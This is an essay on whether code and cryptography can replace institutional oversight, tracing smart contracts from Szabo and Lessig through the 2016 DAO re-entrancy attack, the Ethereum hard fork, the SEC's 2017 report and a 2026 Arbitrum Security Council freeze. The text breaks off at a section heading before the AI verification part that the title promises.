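# When technical guarantees can replace institutional oversight: smart contracts, certificate authorities and AI verification

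## What an overseer does and what a technical guarantee can do instead

Technical assurance is a guarantee, or evidence of compliance, that comes from code, cryptography, hardware or the technical review of a system. Institutional oversight is supervision by a body that can set rules, judge cases, order remedies and answer for its own conduct, such as a court, a financial regulator or a food inspectorate. Since the 1990s programmers, and a fair number of lawyers, have proposed that technical assurance take over work that institutions do. They proposed it first for contracts and payments, and lately for artificial intelligence. Whether it can depends a good deal on which part of the work one has in mind, because overseers do several rather different things. Restaurant hygiene shows six of them:

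1. Setting rules: a city council decides that restaurants must keep raw meat below 5°C.
2. Checking compliance: an inspector puts a thermometer in the fridge.
3. Judging unforeseen cases: a storm cuts the power for nine hours, and somebody has to say whether the restaurant broke the rule.
4. Reversing errors: the inspector misread the thermometer and closed the place, and an appeals panel reopens it.
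5. Compensating victims: a court orders the owner to pay the customers who fell ill.
6. Punishing violators: the city fines the owner or takes away the licence.

One body rarely does all six jobs, and the jobs overlap (a ruling on the power cut comes close to making a new rule). Separating them is still useful because it shows which ones a device could take over. A sealed temperature logger that uploads a reading every minute would do the checking better than an inspector who visits twice a year. It would give customers who fell ill better evidence for their lawyer, but no other help.

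### Szabo's vending machine

The idea of building enforcement into machines is older than the blockchains that made it famous. In *Smart Contracts*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1996) defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, including the procedures for carrying them out. By "smart" he meant only that such a contract could do more than a paper one. He wanted to embed contract terms in hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive. His model was the vending machine, which takes coins and dispenses the product and change without the buyer and owner having to trust each other. This arrangement is safe as long as breaking into the machine costs more than the till holds, so the guarantee is economic and weakens as the sum inside grows.

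In a 2018 guest lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 6*, Harvard Law School professor Lawrence Lessig discussed a drinks machine that displays one term, ten cents for a Dr Pepper. American law adds terms that aren't on the machine, including that the drink is safe. If the bottle contains gasoline, the customer has a legal claim even though the mechanism worked perfectly. So even this very simple smart contract covers only the exchange and leaves the rest of the bargain to courts.

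Szabo distinguished proactive security from reactive security. Proactive security makes a breach difficult in the first place, as a combination lock does for a room of trade secrets. Reactive security deals with a breach as it begins or after it has happened, and it relies on evidence, such as a video recording or a signature that a claimant can show to a judge. He wrote that good design could reduce the need for reactive security but not eliminate it, and he assumed that many smart contracts would still have an arbitrator.

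His distinction gives us two kinds of technical assurance, code that prevents an act and evidence that reveals it. Expert review is a third. A specialist examines a system and vouches for it, as when a security firm reads a smart contract's code before launch. The value of this professional opinion depends on the reviewer's skill, time and independence. Here is roughly what the three kinds can do for the six jobs.

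| Job | Code that prevents an act | Evidence that reveals an act | Expert review that vouches for a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Applies a rule that people have chosen | None | Can show that a rule misses its purpose |
| Checking compliance | Makes checking needless for acts the code controls | Its main use | Covers the version reviewed, on the day of review |
| Judging unforeseen cases | None; it applies the rule as written | Gives the judge facts | Can foresee some cases and advise on others |
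| Reversing errors | Only if the designers built a way back | Shows what to restore | Can find the error but not undo it |
| Compensating victims | Can pay from money it already holds | Supports a claim | None, unless the reviewer accepts liability |
| Punishing violators | Can forfeit a deposit | Helps to identify the violator | None |

Technical guarantees are clearly strongest at checking. When code compensates or punishes, it uses money already deposited and responds to events described in advance.

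### Hashes, signatures, proofs and ledgers

Most of the technical assurance at issue rests on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and if the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone who kept yesterday's hash can therefore tell whether the file has changed since.

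A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can sign a message, but anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered. Szabo thought "digital seal" was a better name, because anyone who copies the private key can sign with it. A signature links a message only to a key, so someone must vouch that the key belongs to a particular person or website. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities do this.

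A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A customer with a digitally signed identity document could prove that she is over 18 without showing her name, address or date of birth.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of, with no central operator. The computers add new entries in blocks, and every block contains the hash of the one before it, so anybody who rewrites an old entry breaks all the later links and the other computers reject the altered copy. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, describe the public kind as open to anyone who wants to join, and as append-only: people can add data under fixed criteria but cannot edit or remove it. Many blockchains also run programs, and "smart contract" has come to mean such a program, one that holds assets and moves them by its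 own rules. No one can alter or stop it unilaterally. (The adverb matters, because enough participants acting together can change a blockchain's rules.)

All these tools protect records and messages, but they don't establish whether a record was true when somebody entered it. As a student at Lessig's lecture pointed out, a contract to pay $3.50 a bushel for corn cannot run on the Ethereum blockchain alone, because the blockchain cannot verify that the farmer delivered any corn. Somebody outside has to report the delivery, and programmers call a service that feeds in such reports an oracle. Punishment also requires information the blockchain may not hold. A signed transaction permanently binds the owner of a key, but as De Filippi and colleagues point out, users of public blockchains need not disclose who they are, so a regulator may be able to prove which key signed a transaction without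 knowing whom to summon.

### Two meanings of "code is law"

Lessig used the phrase "code is law" to argue that software needs scrutiny, although people who want code to replace institutions often quote it for nearly the opposite purpose. In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) told civil-liberties campaigners to watch the software coming out of Silicon Valley, "West Coast Code", as closely as the statutes coming out of Congress, "East Coast Code". One of his examples was the cookie, a small file stored on a user's machine. The makers of the Netscape browser introduced cookies in 1995, which made it easier to gather data about users. Hardly anyone objected, although a law to the same effect would have had to pass through a legislature.

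Lessig made the argument in full in an essay the following January, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. Software design, he argued, determines who can stay anonymous online, who can monitor whom and what people can say, and people can rewrite that software. He compared two systems of digital identity. One lets a user prove a single fact, such as being an adult, and the other discloses everything on the certificate each time. Engineers can build either, but they will build the private one only if the market or the law gives them a reason to. He concluded that somebody will choose these rules whether or not the public takes part. Of the six jobs, programmers were already doing the job of setting rules, and Lessig wanted them to answer for it as legislators do.

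The blockchain meaning came later and has a mild version and a bold one. *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* gives the mild one, that whatever the code executes on the blockchain is final. Arvicco, a supporter of the Ethereum Classic blockchain, wrote it in 2016 after most Ethereum users had agreed to undo an attack on an investment fund called The DAO. Arvicco compared the rule to gravity: a piano pushed out of a window will fall, and the person who pushed it can still go to prison. In this view, disputes belong in the ordinary legal system, because a blockchain community has no body of law, due process or appeal procedure for settling them. Courts keep their role, but no one has the power to reverse an entry on the ledger.

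The bold version of "code is law" holds that whatever a program permits is lawful. *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (2026), by the American lawyers Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes, traces the spread of this view, down to litigants who plead it as a defence. They argue that code fixes what people can do and records what they did, whereas rights, duties and remedies come from law. A legislature or a private contract can attach legal effects to what a program does, but the authority then comes from the statute or the contract. That seems right as a description of how courts work. Lessig similarly says that code is law but not the only law, and in *¿El código sigue siendo ley?* (Dávila, De Filippi and Lessig, 2023) he recalls feeling a little guilty on hearing crypto defendants use his phrase.

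De Filippi and colleagues make a better argument for blockchain rules than the bold version. They argue that the rules of a public blockchain bind everyone equally and nobody stands above them, which is part of what people value in the rule of law. On an ordinary online platform, by contrast, the company can change the code to suit itself. The argument depends on nobody in practice holding override power, the ability to change or reverse what the code has done. It also covers only the even application of rules, which is far short of all six jobs.

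### An escrow for a house sale

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a house, with handover on 31 March. Neither side wants to go first, so ordinarily an escrow agent, often a lawyer, holds the money until the title has changed hands. A smart contract, which is a program, can hold it instead. The buyer sends the money to the program in digital currency. If, by the end of 31 March, the land registry issues a digitally signed notice that the buyer owns the property, the program pays the seller. Otherwise it returns the money to the buyer.

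When nothing goes wrong, this arrangement works well, arguably better than the agent. The seller can see that the money exists, the buyer cannot withdraw it early, and no agent can run off with it. The parties set the rule, and the program checks the registry's signature and applies the rule. In the MIT lecture, Lessig thought such devices were most valuable where courts are weak or far away, because they could allow deals between parties who might otherwise not deal at all, such as one in Rwanda and one in Alaska. He also described a flight-delay policy that automatically pays $200 if the plane is more than an hour late. An occasional mistake is tolerable in such a policy, since courts also make mistakes and cost far more.

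On 20 March the house burns down.

Nothing in the program refers to the building, so it can run exactly as written and still produce the wrong result. If the signed transfer papers are already at the registry, the notice arrives on schedule and the seller collects $400,000 for a plot with a ruin on it. If the seller holds the papers back, the buyer gets a full refund, which may also be wrong, because legal systems differ on who bears the loss between signing and handover.

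The buyer and seller could have written a fire clause, and many paper contracts include one. The program might refund the buyer on receiving a signed statement from the insurer that the house is a total loss. But that clause doesn't settle what happens if the fire destroys only the kitchen, the insurer needs until May to decide, or the seller left a heater on. Lessig's own example was a house hit by a meteor. He imagined an outcome with a 0.002% chance of happening, which on a $400,000 house is an expected loss of $8, so an hour of negotiation over it would be wasted. Sensible parties leave the matter vague and let a judge decide if it ever arises. Programmers have less freedom to do this, because a program has to do something in every case, even if it only holds the money.

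Usha Rodrigues's *Law and the Blockchain* (2019) centres on this problem. Every contract is incomplete, since nobody can foresee and bargain over everything. Off the blockchain, a court decides what rule fills a gap. A contract that consists only of code also has gaps, but it has no step at which a court can fill them unless the programmers built one in. Courts can still reach identifiable people, so the buyer would have to sue the seller personally for money the program has already paid.

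So a judge, or someone in a similar role, has to decide who bears the loss. Reversing the payment then requires an order against the seller, because the program has no instruction for taking the money back. The program could provide some of the compensation. It could return the $400,000 if it still held the money, or pay out a deposit the seller had made, but the buyer's hotel bills and the seller's burnt furniture would have to be claimed from an insurer or whoever was at fault. The house is outside the network's control, and *Smart Contract Templates*, a 2016 paper on legally enforceable smart contracts, states that a network can enforce only obligations under its control.

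Punishment stays with the state. If the seller set the fire, the police and a criminal court have to deal with it. Code can make things worse. In the same lecture, Lessig joked about offering $10,000 to anyone who would burn down his parents' house, and explained that a court would refuse to enforce such a contract, whereas a program holding the money would pay once it received a report of the fire.

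The parties can repair much of this by adding a person. In a common design, the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator each hold a key, and any two of them can release the money by signing. The arbitrator can then hear about the fire, weigh the insurer's report and side with one party or split the sum. That restores judgement, but it also raises the questions of who chose the arbitrator, under what rules, and who steps in if the arbitrator is related to the seller. When a student suggested that a special court for Ethereum could take hard cases, Lessig replied that it would need another court above it, because governments would not tolerate one that answered to nobody.

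## The DAO: the attack and the fork that reversed it

In the spring of 2016, between 10,000 and 20,000 people put about $150 million into The DAO, a smart contract with no arbitrator. The name was short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", and the contract ran on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is ether. Seven weeks after it opened, an unknown person used a mistake in the code to take nearly a third of the money. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers then adopted a change to the blockchain that gave the money back.

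### A fund without managers

The DAO was a venture fund with no board. Investors sent ether to the contract and received tokens, and token holders were to vote on which projects to fund, with larger holders getting more votes. The contract was about 900 lines of code, according to DuPont's history *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*. A small company called Slock.it did most of the design and also had the most popular proposal for spending the money (an internet-connected lock for short-term lets). About a dozen "curators", including Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin, were the nearest thing to a board. They could veto certain actions, but neither they nor Slock.it could switch the contract off.

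A member who disagreed with the majority could leave by "splitting", which moved their share of the ether into a new fund with the same code, called a child DAO.

The organisers told buyers that the code would prevail wherever it conflicted with a plain-language explanation. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a partisan but detailed history of the affair, reproduces the website's terms, which describe every such explanation as educational and state that "The DAO’s code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation." This is about as close as a real product has come to the bold version of "code is law", although the code still drew its authority from a sentence in English.

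American law treated the fund as a partnership whether or not its members wanted one. Rodrigues explains that two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership automatically, without filing anything. Each token holder therefore faced, in theory, unlimited liability for the fund's debts, but most were pseudonymous, so a creditor would have had trouble finding anyone to sue.

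The fund took in just under 12 million ether, about 14% of all the ether in existence. Estimates of its value differ because the price of ether moved so much. The usual figure is $150 million. DuPont gives $250 million, which is close to what the ether was worth on the day of the attack, when the price was about $20.

### Warnings before the attack

In late May, while the fund was still taking money, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) asked its curators and members to hold off spending any. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* described a bias in the voting. Someone who expected a proposal to lose money had reason to abstain instead of voting no, because voting tied up their tokens until the ballot closed. The paper also warned that members who left by splitting were open to attack as they did so. These were incentive problems, which even a bug-free program could have had.

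The coding mistake was a separate problem, of a general type that programmers already knew about. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on Hacking, Distributed, a research blog to which Sirer contributed, mentions that the security firm Least Authority had identified it when auditing Ethereum's underlying machinery. The programmer Peter Vessenes published a post about it on 9 June, according to Gerard's *The DAO*. Another Ethereum project, MakerDAO, tested the attack on its own code, found that it worked and alerted The DAO's developers.

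On 12 June Stephen Tual, Slock.it's chief operating officer, announced that no funds were at risk. He reasoned that the vulnerable code paid out investment rewards, and the fund had not yet earned any. DuPont calls the statement technically true. That seems too generous, because *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) showed from the code that the attack worked just as well with an empty reward account.

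Slock.it was preparing a corrected version but had no power to install it. Token holders would first have to approve the upgrade after a two-week review, and then miners, the operators whose computers assemble Ethereum's blocks, would have to adopt it. The process would have been slow even without the review, since turnout in The DAO's votes never reached 10%, as Buterin later recalled in *Proof of Stake*. An ordinary fund manager who heard of a flaw in the payment system could have stopped payments that afternoon, but The DAO's designers had deliberately left out such a manager. The attack began five days after Tual's announcement.

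### How the attack worked

On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can trigger code that the contract's author has written. A contract that pays somebody may therefore hand control to a stranger's program for a moment, and that program can use the moment to call the first contract again. Programmers call this re-entrancy. It does damage when the paying contract has not yet recorded the payment. Here is a simplified version of the fault:

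```
withdraw():
    amount = balance[caller]
    send amount to caller        // the caller's own code runs here
    balance[caller] = 0          // the record changes only now
```

The attacker's contract can be very short:

```
when ether arrives:
    if there have been fewer than 3 payments:
        call withdraw() again
```

Suppose the attacker has a genuine balance of 10 ether in a fund that holds 1,000, and calls `withdraw` three times in all.

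| Step | Recorded balance | Total paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First call reads a balance of 10 and sends 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's code makes a second call, which reads 10 and sends 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Attacker's code makes a third call, which reads 10 and sends 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Attacker's code stops; all three calls finish and set the balance to 0 | 0 | 30 |

The attacker leaves with 30 ether, 20 of which belonged to other people. If the programmer had swapped the last two lines of `withdraw`, the second call would have read a balance of zero and sent nothing. *Genesis* compares the trick to a coin on a string in a vending machine.

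The real attack went through the split function, so the ether landed in a child DAO and not directly in the attacker's hands. Daian reconstructed it from the code and the public ledger:

1. The attacker proposed a split under the title "Lonely, so Lonely" and waited out the compulsory week of debate.
2. The attacker's contract then called the split function, which moved its share of the ether into the child DAO.
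3. Before cancelling the attacker's tokens, The DAO paid out the reward due to a departing member. The sum was 0.00000002 ether, but the payment triggered the attacker's code.
4. That code called the split function again. The tokens were still on record, so the function moved the same share a second time. Ethereum's limit on nested calls allowed about 30 repetitions.
5. Before the calls finished and The DAO set the balance to zero, the attacker's code passed the tokens to a second account. The DAO emptied an account that had nothing in it, the tokens came back, and the cycle started over.

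On 17 June, a Reddit user called ledgerwatch warned, "I think TheDAO is getting drained right now." By the time the attack stopped, the attacker had taken about 3.6 million ether, some 30% of the fund.

Several reviewers had read this code without seeing the problem. Daian argues that they missed it because they checked functions one at a time, and the fault arose only from two functions together. Slock.it's corrected version would also have failed. It recorded the reward before paying it, so a second request would have paid zero, but on Ethereum even a payment of zero runs the recipient's code.

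A letter supposedly from the attacker soon circulated online. The writer claimed 3,641,694 ether as rightful property, arguing that The DAO's terms made the code the agreement and the code allowed the withdrawal. DuPont thinks anyone with a formal understanding of law would find this argument almost comic, since it treats intent as irrelevant and puts a website's terms above legal process. But in 73 Reddit discussions from the period, he found a good deal of sympathy for it, including from people who stood to lose their own money.

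### The waiting period and the counter-attack

The attacker could not spend the ether yet. A child DAO ran the same code as its parent, which locked a new fund's money for a creation period of 27 days. Nobody had designed this delay for emergencies. Buterin announced it in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) on the day of the attack, stressed that Ethereum itself was working properly, and advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract until they had better tools. After the delay expired in mid-July, a withdrawal would still need a new proposal and another week of debate, which fits the 21 July deadline in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*.

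The first response was mostly negotiation and involved very little code. Within hours, Ethereum developers had gathered in a private chat channel and asked the people who ran the main cryptocurrency exchanges to halt trading in ether so that the attacker could not cash out. DuPont reports that some exchanges resisted because a halt might start a panic and might breach their duties to customers. The major ones eventually agreed.

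Meanwhile, about 70% of the fund remained in a contract that anyone could now rob. A group of friendly hackers, whom Fortune (2016) identifies as Robin Hood, used the attacker's method to empty it. They moved the ether into a second child DAO, called the Whitehat DAO to distinguish it from the attacker's "Dark DAO". Without further action, investors could have recovered 0.70 ether for every ether they had put in. The rest was in dispute. The friendly hackers could join the attacker's child DAO and split it again, but the attacker could follow them, and each round would lock the money for several more weeks.

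The volunteers who carried out this rescue took other people's money without legal authority. The rescue depended on their skill and honesty, which the contract did nothing to guarantee.

### Why the soft fork failed

Developers also considered two ways to change Ethereum's rules. In a soft fork, a majority of miners starts refusing something the old rules allowed, and computers with older software still accept the resulting blocks. A hard fork makes a change that older software rejects, so the network splits in two unless everybody adopts it. The soft fork looked milder. Miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, which would freeze the money while people argued about what to do with it.

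*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi 2016) describes how the Ethereum developers let miners vote on the freeze. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and miners jointly control how much gas a block may use. Miners in favour of the freeze would lower this limit from 4.7 million, and doing nothing counted as a vote against. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, the freeze would begin. Most miners had joined pools and left such settings to the pool's operator, so a handful of people effectively held the decision.

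Two days before the deadline, Hacking, Distributed (2016) described a serious flaw in the plan. Gas fees protect miners from nuisance transactions by charging senders for computation. Under the soft fork, an attacker could send a transaction that performed a million heavy calculations and only then interacted with the Dark DAO. A miner would have to run the whole transaction to discover that it was forbidden, then discard it and collect no fee. The attacker could even offer an enormous fee to get to the front of the queue, knowing they would never have to pay it. With enough of these transactions, the blockchain would fill with nearly empty blocks.

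Miners couldn't screen such transactions in advance either. An attacker could easily defeat a search for the Dark DAO's address by disguising it, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, rated the problem's likelihood and severity as high and suggested that the community vote no until somebody found a better solution. Miners moved the gas limit back above 4 million almost immediately, according to the DAO Wiki, and 30 June passed without a freeze.

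A week later, Hacking, Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) generalised the result. It argues that the same attack would punish any majority of miners who tried to exclude transactions based on what they do when they run. This is good news for anyone who wants a neutral ledger, but in July 2016 it also meant that Ethereum's users had lost their moderate option. They could only leave the money where the code had put it or override the code outright.

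### The hard fork and who decided on it

In *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), posted on 15 July, the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that paid for much of the software, said that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork, so the developers would turn to the community. The post also contained a finished specification for the fork. At block 1,920,000, all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs would move to a new contract whose only purpose was to pay token holders 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens.

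The developers measured opinion with a website called Carbonvote, where each ether counted as one vote. About 87% of the ether voting was in favour, by Futurism's count. Buterin put turnout at only 4.5% of all ether, so holders of roughly 4% had voted yes. According to *Genesis*, turnout was 6%, a single address supplied a quarter of the votes, and the developers announced and closed the poll within 12 hours, while half the world was asleep. Buterin later wrote that such low turnout makes it hard for a result to seem legitimate and easy for a few large holders to swing it.

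The poll determined only the default setting in Geth, the foundation's version of the Ethereum software, and every operator could choose the other setting. The default still mattered because many operators upgrade routinely without reading the options, and after the poll, those who did so would join the fork.

Miners then chose between the two versions by running one of them. Buterin, in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), reported that about 85% of them were mining on the new chain when block 1,920,000 arrived on 20 July. The fork moved about 12 million ether out of the Dark DAO and the Whitehat DAO, and 4.5 million of it had already gone back to investors by the time he wrote. The new software did this by moving certain balances in a way the old rules did not permit. All the old blocks stayed in place, including the record of the attack, and nobody else's transactions changed. Fortune called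 this a full rollback, and The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes a return to an earlier state, but both are wrong about the mechanism.

Developers wrote the change and chose when to ask about it, a small and wealthy minority of ether holders set the default, and miners put the change into effect. Exchanges and other businesses completed it by treating the new chain as the real one. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin cited the poll and the adoption by businesses as the foundation's reasons for putting its resources behind the new chain. No group could have made the change alone, a constraint that a company changing its own database doesn't face, but together they could override a ledger that most investors had believed nobody could alter.

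### The case for the fork and Ethereum Classic's case against it

Supporters of the fork wanted to return money to people whose only mistake had been to trust a new technology. Hacking, Distributed estimated that without a fork, investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on how the fight between the child DAOs went. The Block recalls a more practical worry, that an attack this size could derail Ethereum, which was a year old. Some also feared that the attacker would have lasting influence over the network. Ethereum planned to replace miners with proof of stake, a system in which people who hold ether validate the blocks, and the attacker would own about 4% of all ether. The designers of that system denied that this would be a danger, according to *Genesis*. The fork was also narrow, since it left every account outside The DAO unchanged and anyone who objected could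 stay on the old chain.

Some miners refused the change and kept adding blocks to the original ledger, which survived under the name Ethereum Classic. Within days the exchange Poloniex listed its currency, ETC. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now owned an equal amount on each chain. This caused trouble because a signed payment on one chain was often valid on the other. A person could sell ETC and find that somebody had copied the transaction on the other chain and moved their ether as well. The developers had known about this risk and released the fork without protection against it.

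The supporters' declaration of independence says that the "blockchain represents absolute truth", and Ethereum Classic has defended that position since. *Genesis* gives the fuller argument. Ethereum's website had invited programmers to "Build Unstoppable Applications", and people had contributed money and work relying on that promise. The blockchain worked correctly on 17 June, and the fault was in one contract. Its investors had accepted terms that made the code final, and they would have kept any profits. Rescuing them harmed every other user by splitting the network and weakening Ethereum's promise. Many of the most influential people calling for a rescue had bought tokens or endorsed the fund as curators.

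Arvicco objected mainly to the lack of any procedure. Ethereum's users had reversed this theft but not smaller ones, and he wondered whom a victim needed to know to get the same help. He also expected courts to notice that once a community has shown it can reverse a transaction, a judge can order it to reverse another.

*Genesis* is least convincing where it calls the fork unnecessary. It treats the 30% in the Dark DAO as practically recovered, because the friendly hackers could keep splitting it until the attacker gave up or somebody unmasked him. That would have required volunteers to watch a contract and respond on time every few weeks, perhaps for years. On the Ethereum Classic chain, where nobody had moved the money, the volunteers stopped, and the attacker obtained about 3.5 million ETC. *Genesis* blames them for giving up, but a recovery that depended on a few unpaid people staying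 interested was never very secure.

Later events on Ethereum Classic are also a problem for the idea of leaving everything to code. Nobody altered the ledger there, but investors still depended throughout on the judgement of a few unaccountable people. The friendly hackers still held the other 70% of the fund on that chain. Without consulting the owners, they sent about half of it to exchanges to convert it into ether, and the exchanges froze most of the deposits. The owners got their ETC back only after this plan had failed and the group had set up a withdrawal contract.

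Arvicco's point about procedure is much harder to answer. The fork did two of an overseer's six jobs very well. It reversed an error and compensated the victims within five weeks, far faster than a court would have. But somebody first had to judge an unforeseen case by deciding whether a withdrawal that the code allowed was a theft. Nobody heard evidence on that question or published a standard for future cases, and there was no appeal.

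### How scholars have read the fork

DuPont argues that the vision of government by code broke down when the attack happened. People then used existing friendships and reputations to persuade and pressure one another, "with nary a line of code in sight". His evidence is mostly Reddit posts that he collected afterwards, and he concedes that they probably over-represent idealists and under-represent quiet speculators. The sequence of events still supports his account. Developers woke each other up, telephoned exchanges, and lobbied miners, and personal connections mattered a good deal.

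*Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018), by the philosopher Wessel Reijers, De Filippi and others, analyses the case through a dispute between two Weimar-era jurists. Hans Kelsen described a legal system as a closed order of rules, each valid because a higher rule authorises it. Carl Schmitt replied that no set of rules can provide for every emergency, and that the real sovereign is whoever decides that an emergency exists and suspends the rules, in what he called a state of exception. The paper likens a blockchain's rules to Kelsen's closed order and the response to the DAO attack to Schmitt's exception. The code had no rule for its own suspension, so the decision was made outside it, by people whose influence the code did not mention and could not limit.

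This reading explains a lot, though "sovereign" may be too strong a word for a loose coalition that couldn't stop 15% of miners from leaving with a working copy of the ledger, an option the subjects of a state don't have. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers argue that a public blockchain binds everyone equally and places nobody above the rules. That fairly described Ethereum on an ordinary day in 2016, but not its response to the attack. The holders of a fund with 14% of all the ether could get the rules changed when they lost money, which a person who lost ten ether to the same bug in an obscure contract could not have done.

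By the time of his 2017 notes on governance, Buterin had come to favour consulting several groups, including developers, coin holders and ordinary users, and weighing their answers against established norms, such as not interfering with applications. He wanted people to uphold these norms without writing them into the software, because a clever programmer can obey the letter of a coded rule while defeating its purpose, as the 2016 attacker had done.

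### The regulator's answer in 2017

On 25 July 2017, a year after the fork, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, published its investigation of the fund. It found that DAO tokens were securities, the legal category that includes company shares (SEC, 2017). Federal law requires anyone who offers securities to the public to register the offering with the commission or qualify for an exemption, and The DAO's organisers had done neither.

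The commission applied the test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. Broadly, a security exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The commission found that The DAO's investors had relied on the efforts of Slock.it and the curators, who controlled which proposals could reach a vote. Supporters could argue that token holders ran the fund themselves by voting, but the commission considered them too scattered and too anonymous to exercise real control together. Turnout below 10% tends to support that conclusion.

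The SEC said that whether something is a security depends on the facts and economic realities of the transaction, regardless of the terminology or software used. Because the registration requirement came from a statute, private parties could not remove it by agreement, even if the code was presented on a website as the entire agreement between buyers and the fund.

The SEC brought no charges, which Rodrigues attributes to the fund having already been wound up and its investors repaid. The fork therefore probably protected the organisers from prosecution, in addition to sparing investors a loss. By mid-December 2017 the SEC had taken action against other sellers of digital tokens, including Munchee, PlexCorps and the sellers of two offerings supposedly backed by real estate and diamonds.

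## Emergency freezes and court rulings after later exploits

The people who reversed the DAO theft held no office, and they needed the cooperation of most of Ethereum's miners. Some newer networks, including Arbitrum One, have made a similar power permanent and given it to a small committee. Arbitrum One is a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it by voting. They also elect a 12-member Security Council, any nine of whom can replace the network's core contracts immediately, without a vote of token holders.

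### How nine signatures moved 30,766 ether

On 18 April 2026, thieves stole 116,500 rsETH, worth roughly $292 million, from Kelp DAO. The token rsETH represents ether that people have deposited with Kelp. The thieves used a fraudulent message to take the tokens from a bridge, a system that releases tokens on one blockchain when it receives a message about tokens on another. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), Kelp had only one verifier checking such messages. LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, criticised Kelp for this, and Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default. LayerZero's preliminary findings pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

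The tokens were no longer backed by ether, and the thieves deposited them with the lending service Aave. About 30,766 ether from the theft ended up at an address on Arbitrum One. Law enforcement gave the Security Council information on who controlled the address, and the council decided to act.

Its method used the inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum One, where they run as transactions. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) sets out the steps:

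1. Arbitrum contributors prepared a transaction, and council members checked and signed it.
2. The transaction replaced the inbox with a version that had one extra function, which could send a message in somebody else's name.
3. It used the function to impersonate the thief's address and order a transfer of all the ether to a new address that only a further governance decision can unlock.
4. It put the original inbox back.

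All of this happened inside a single Ethereum transaction, so nobody else had a chance to use the altered inbox.

The council's notice dates the action to 11:26pm Eastern time on 21 April, which must be a day late. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the time as 11:26pm on 20 April, and The Block had published a story by 12:26am on the 21st. Somebody probably mixed up two time zones, since it was already the 21st in London.

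In this "freeze", the council moved the ether out of the account with a transaction the owner never signed. The law firm Travers Smith calls this step "surprising and perhaps controversial" in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. The council didn't have to forge a signature because it suspended, for that one transfer, the rule requiring one. A private key on Arbitrum One therefore protects an account against everybody except nine council members acting together. Objectors also had less recourse than in 2016, when Ethereum Classic's miners could continue with an unchanged copy of the ledger.

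### The frozen ether goes to court

The council had recovered about a quarter of what Kelp lost, and it left the token holders to decide who should get the ether. On 25 April Aave Labs, which develops the lending service, and several other firms proposed putting the ether into a joint effort to restore the backing of rsETH. Token holders overwhelmingly supported the proposal in a preliminary vote.

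A third group then claimed the money: creditors with unpaid American court judgments against North Korea, some for acts of terrorism decades ago. On the evening of 1 May, their law firm served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", meaning the token holders as a body. If the thieves worked for North Korea, the creditors could argue that the ether was North Korean property. Aave LLC, the American arm of Aave Labs, asked the court to cancel the notice on the ground that a thief does not become the owner of what he steals (yyctrader, *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*).

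Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court Imposed Restraining Order* warned that, with the notice in place, moving the funds before a final ruling might expose members of the DAO, including ordinary voters, to unlimited personal liability. Rodrigues saw the same danger for The DAO's investors.

Judge Margaret Garnett heard the parties on 6 May and issued an order two days later. It allowed token holders to vote on sending the ether to a wallet belonging to Aave LLC, and provided that neither the vote nor the transfer would violate the notice. The restraint would still apply once Aave LLC held the ether. Aave Labs' *Constitutional AIP* (2026), the proposal that the firms rewrote to match the order, states that Aave LLC may not sell, lend or distribute the ether until the court allows it. The judge postponed the main question of whether the victims' recovery effort could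 have the money.

The firms had planned to send the ether to a wallet with four keyholders, any three of whom could release it. The rewritten proposal follows the court's order and would send it to one company instead. The four-key wallet gives better protection against a dishonest keyholder, but a company with lawyers and an address is much easier for a judge to deal with.

In 2016 Arvicco expected court orders to follow once a community reversed a transaction, and here the creditors' notice arrived 11 days after the freeze. I doubt the freeze was a mistake from the victims' point of view, because without it there would probably have been no ether left to dispute. But the council's technical ability to move the ether was not enough to return it to Kelp's users.

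### Binance, Bitget and the limits of a court order

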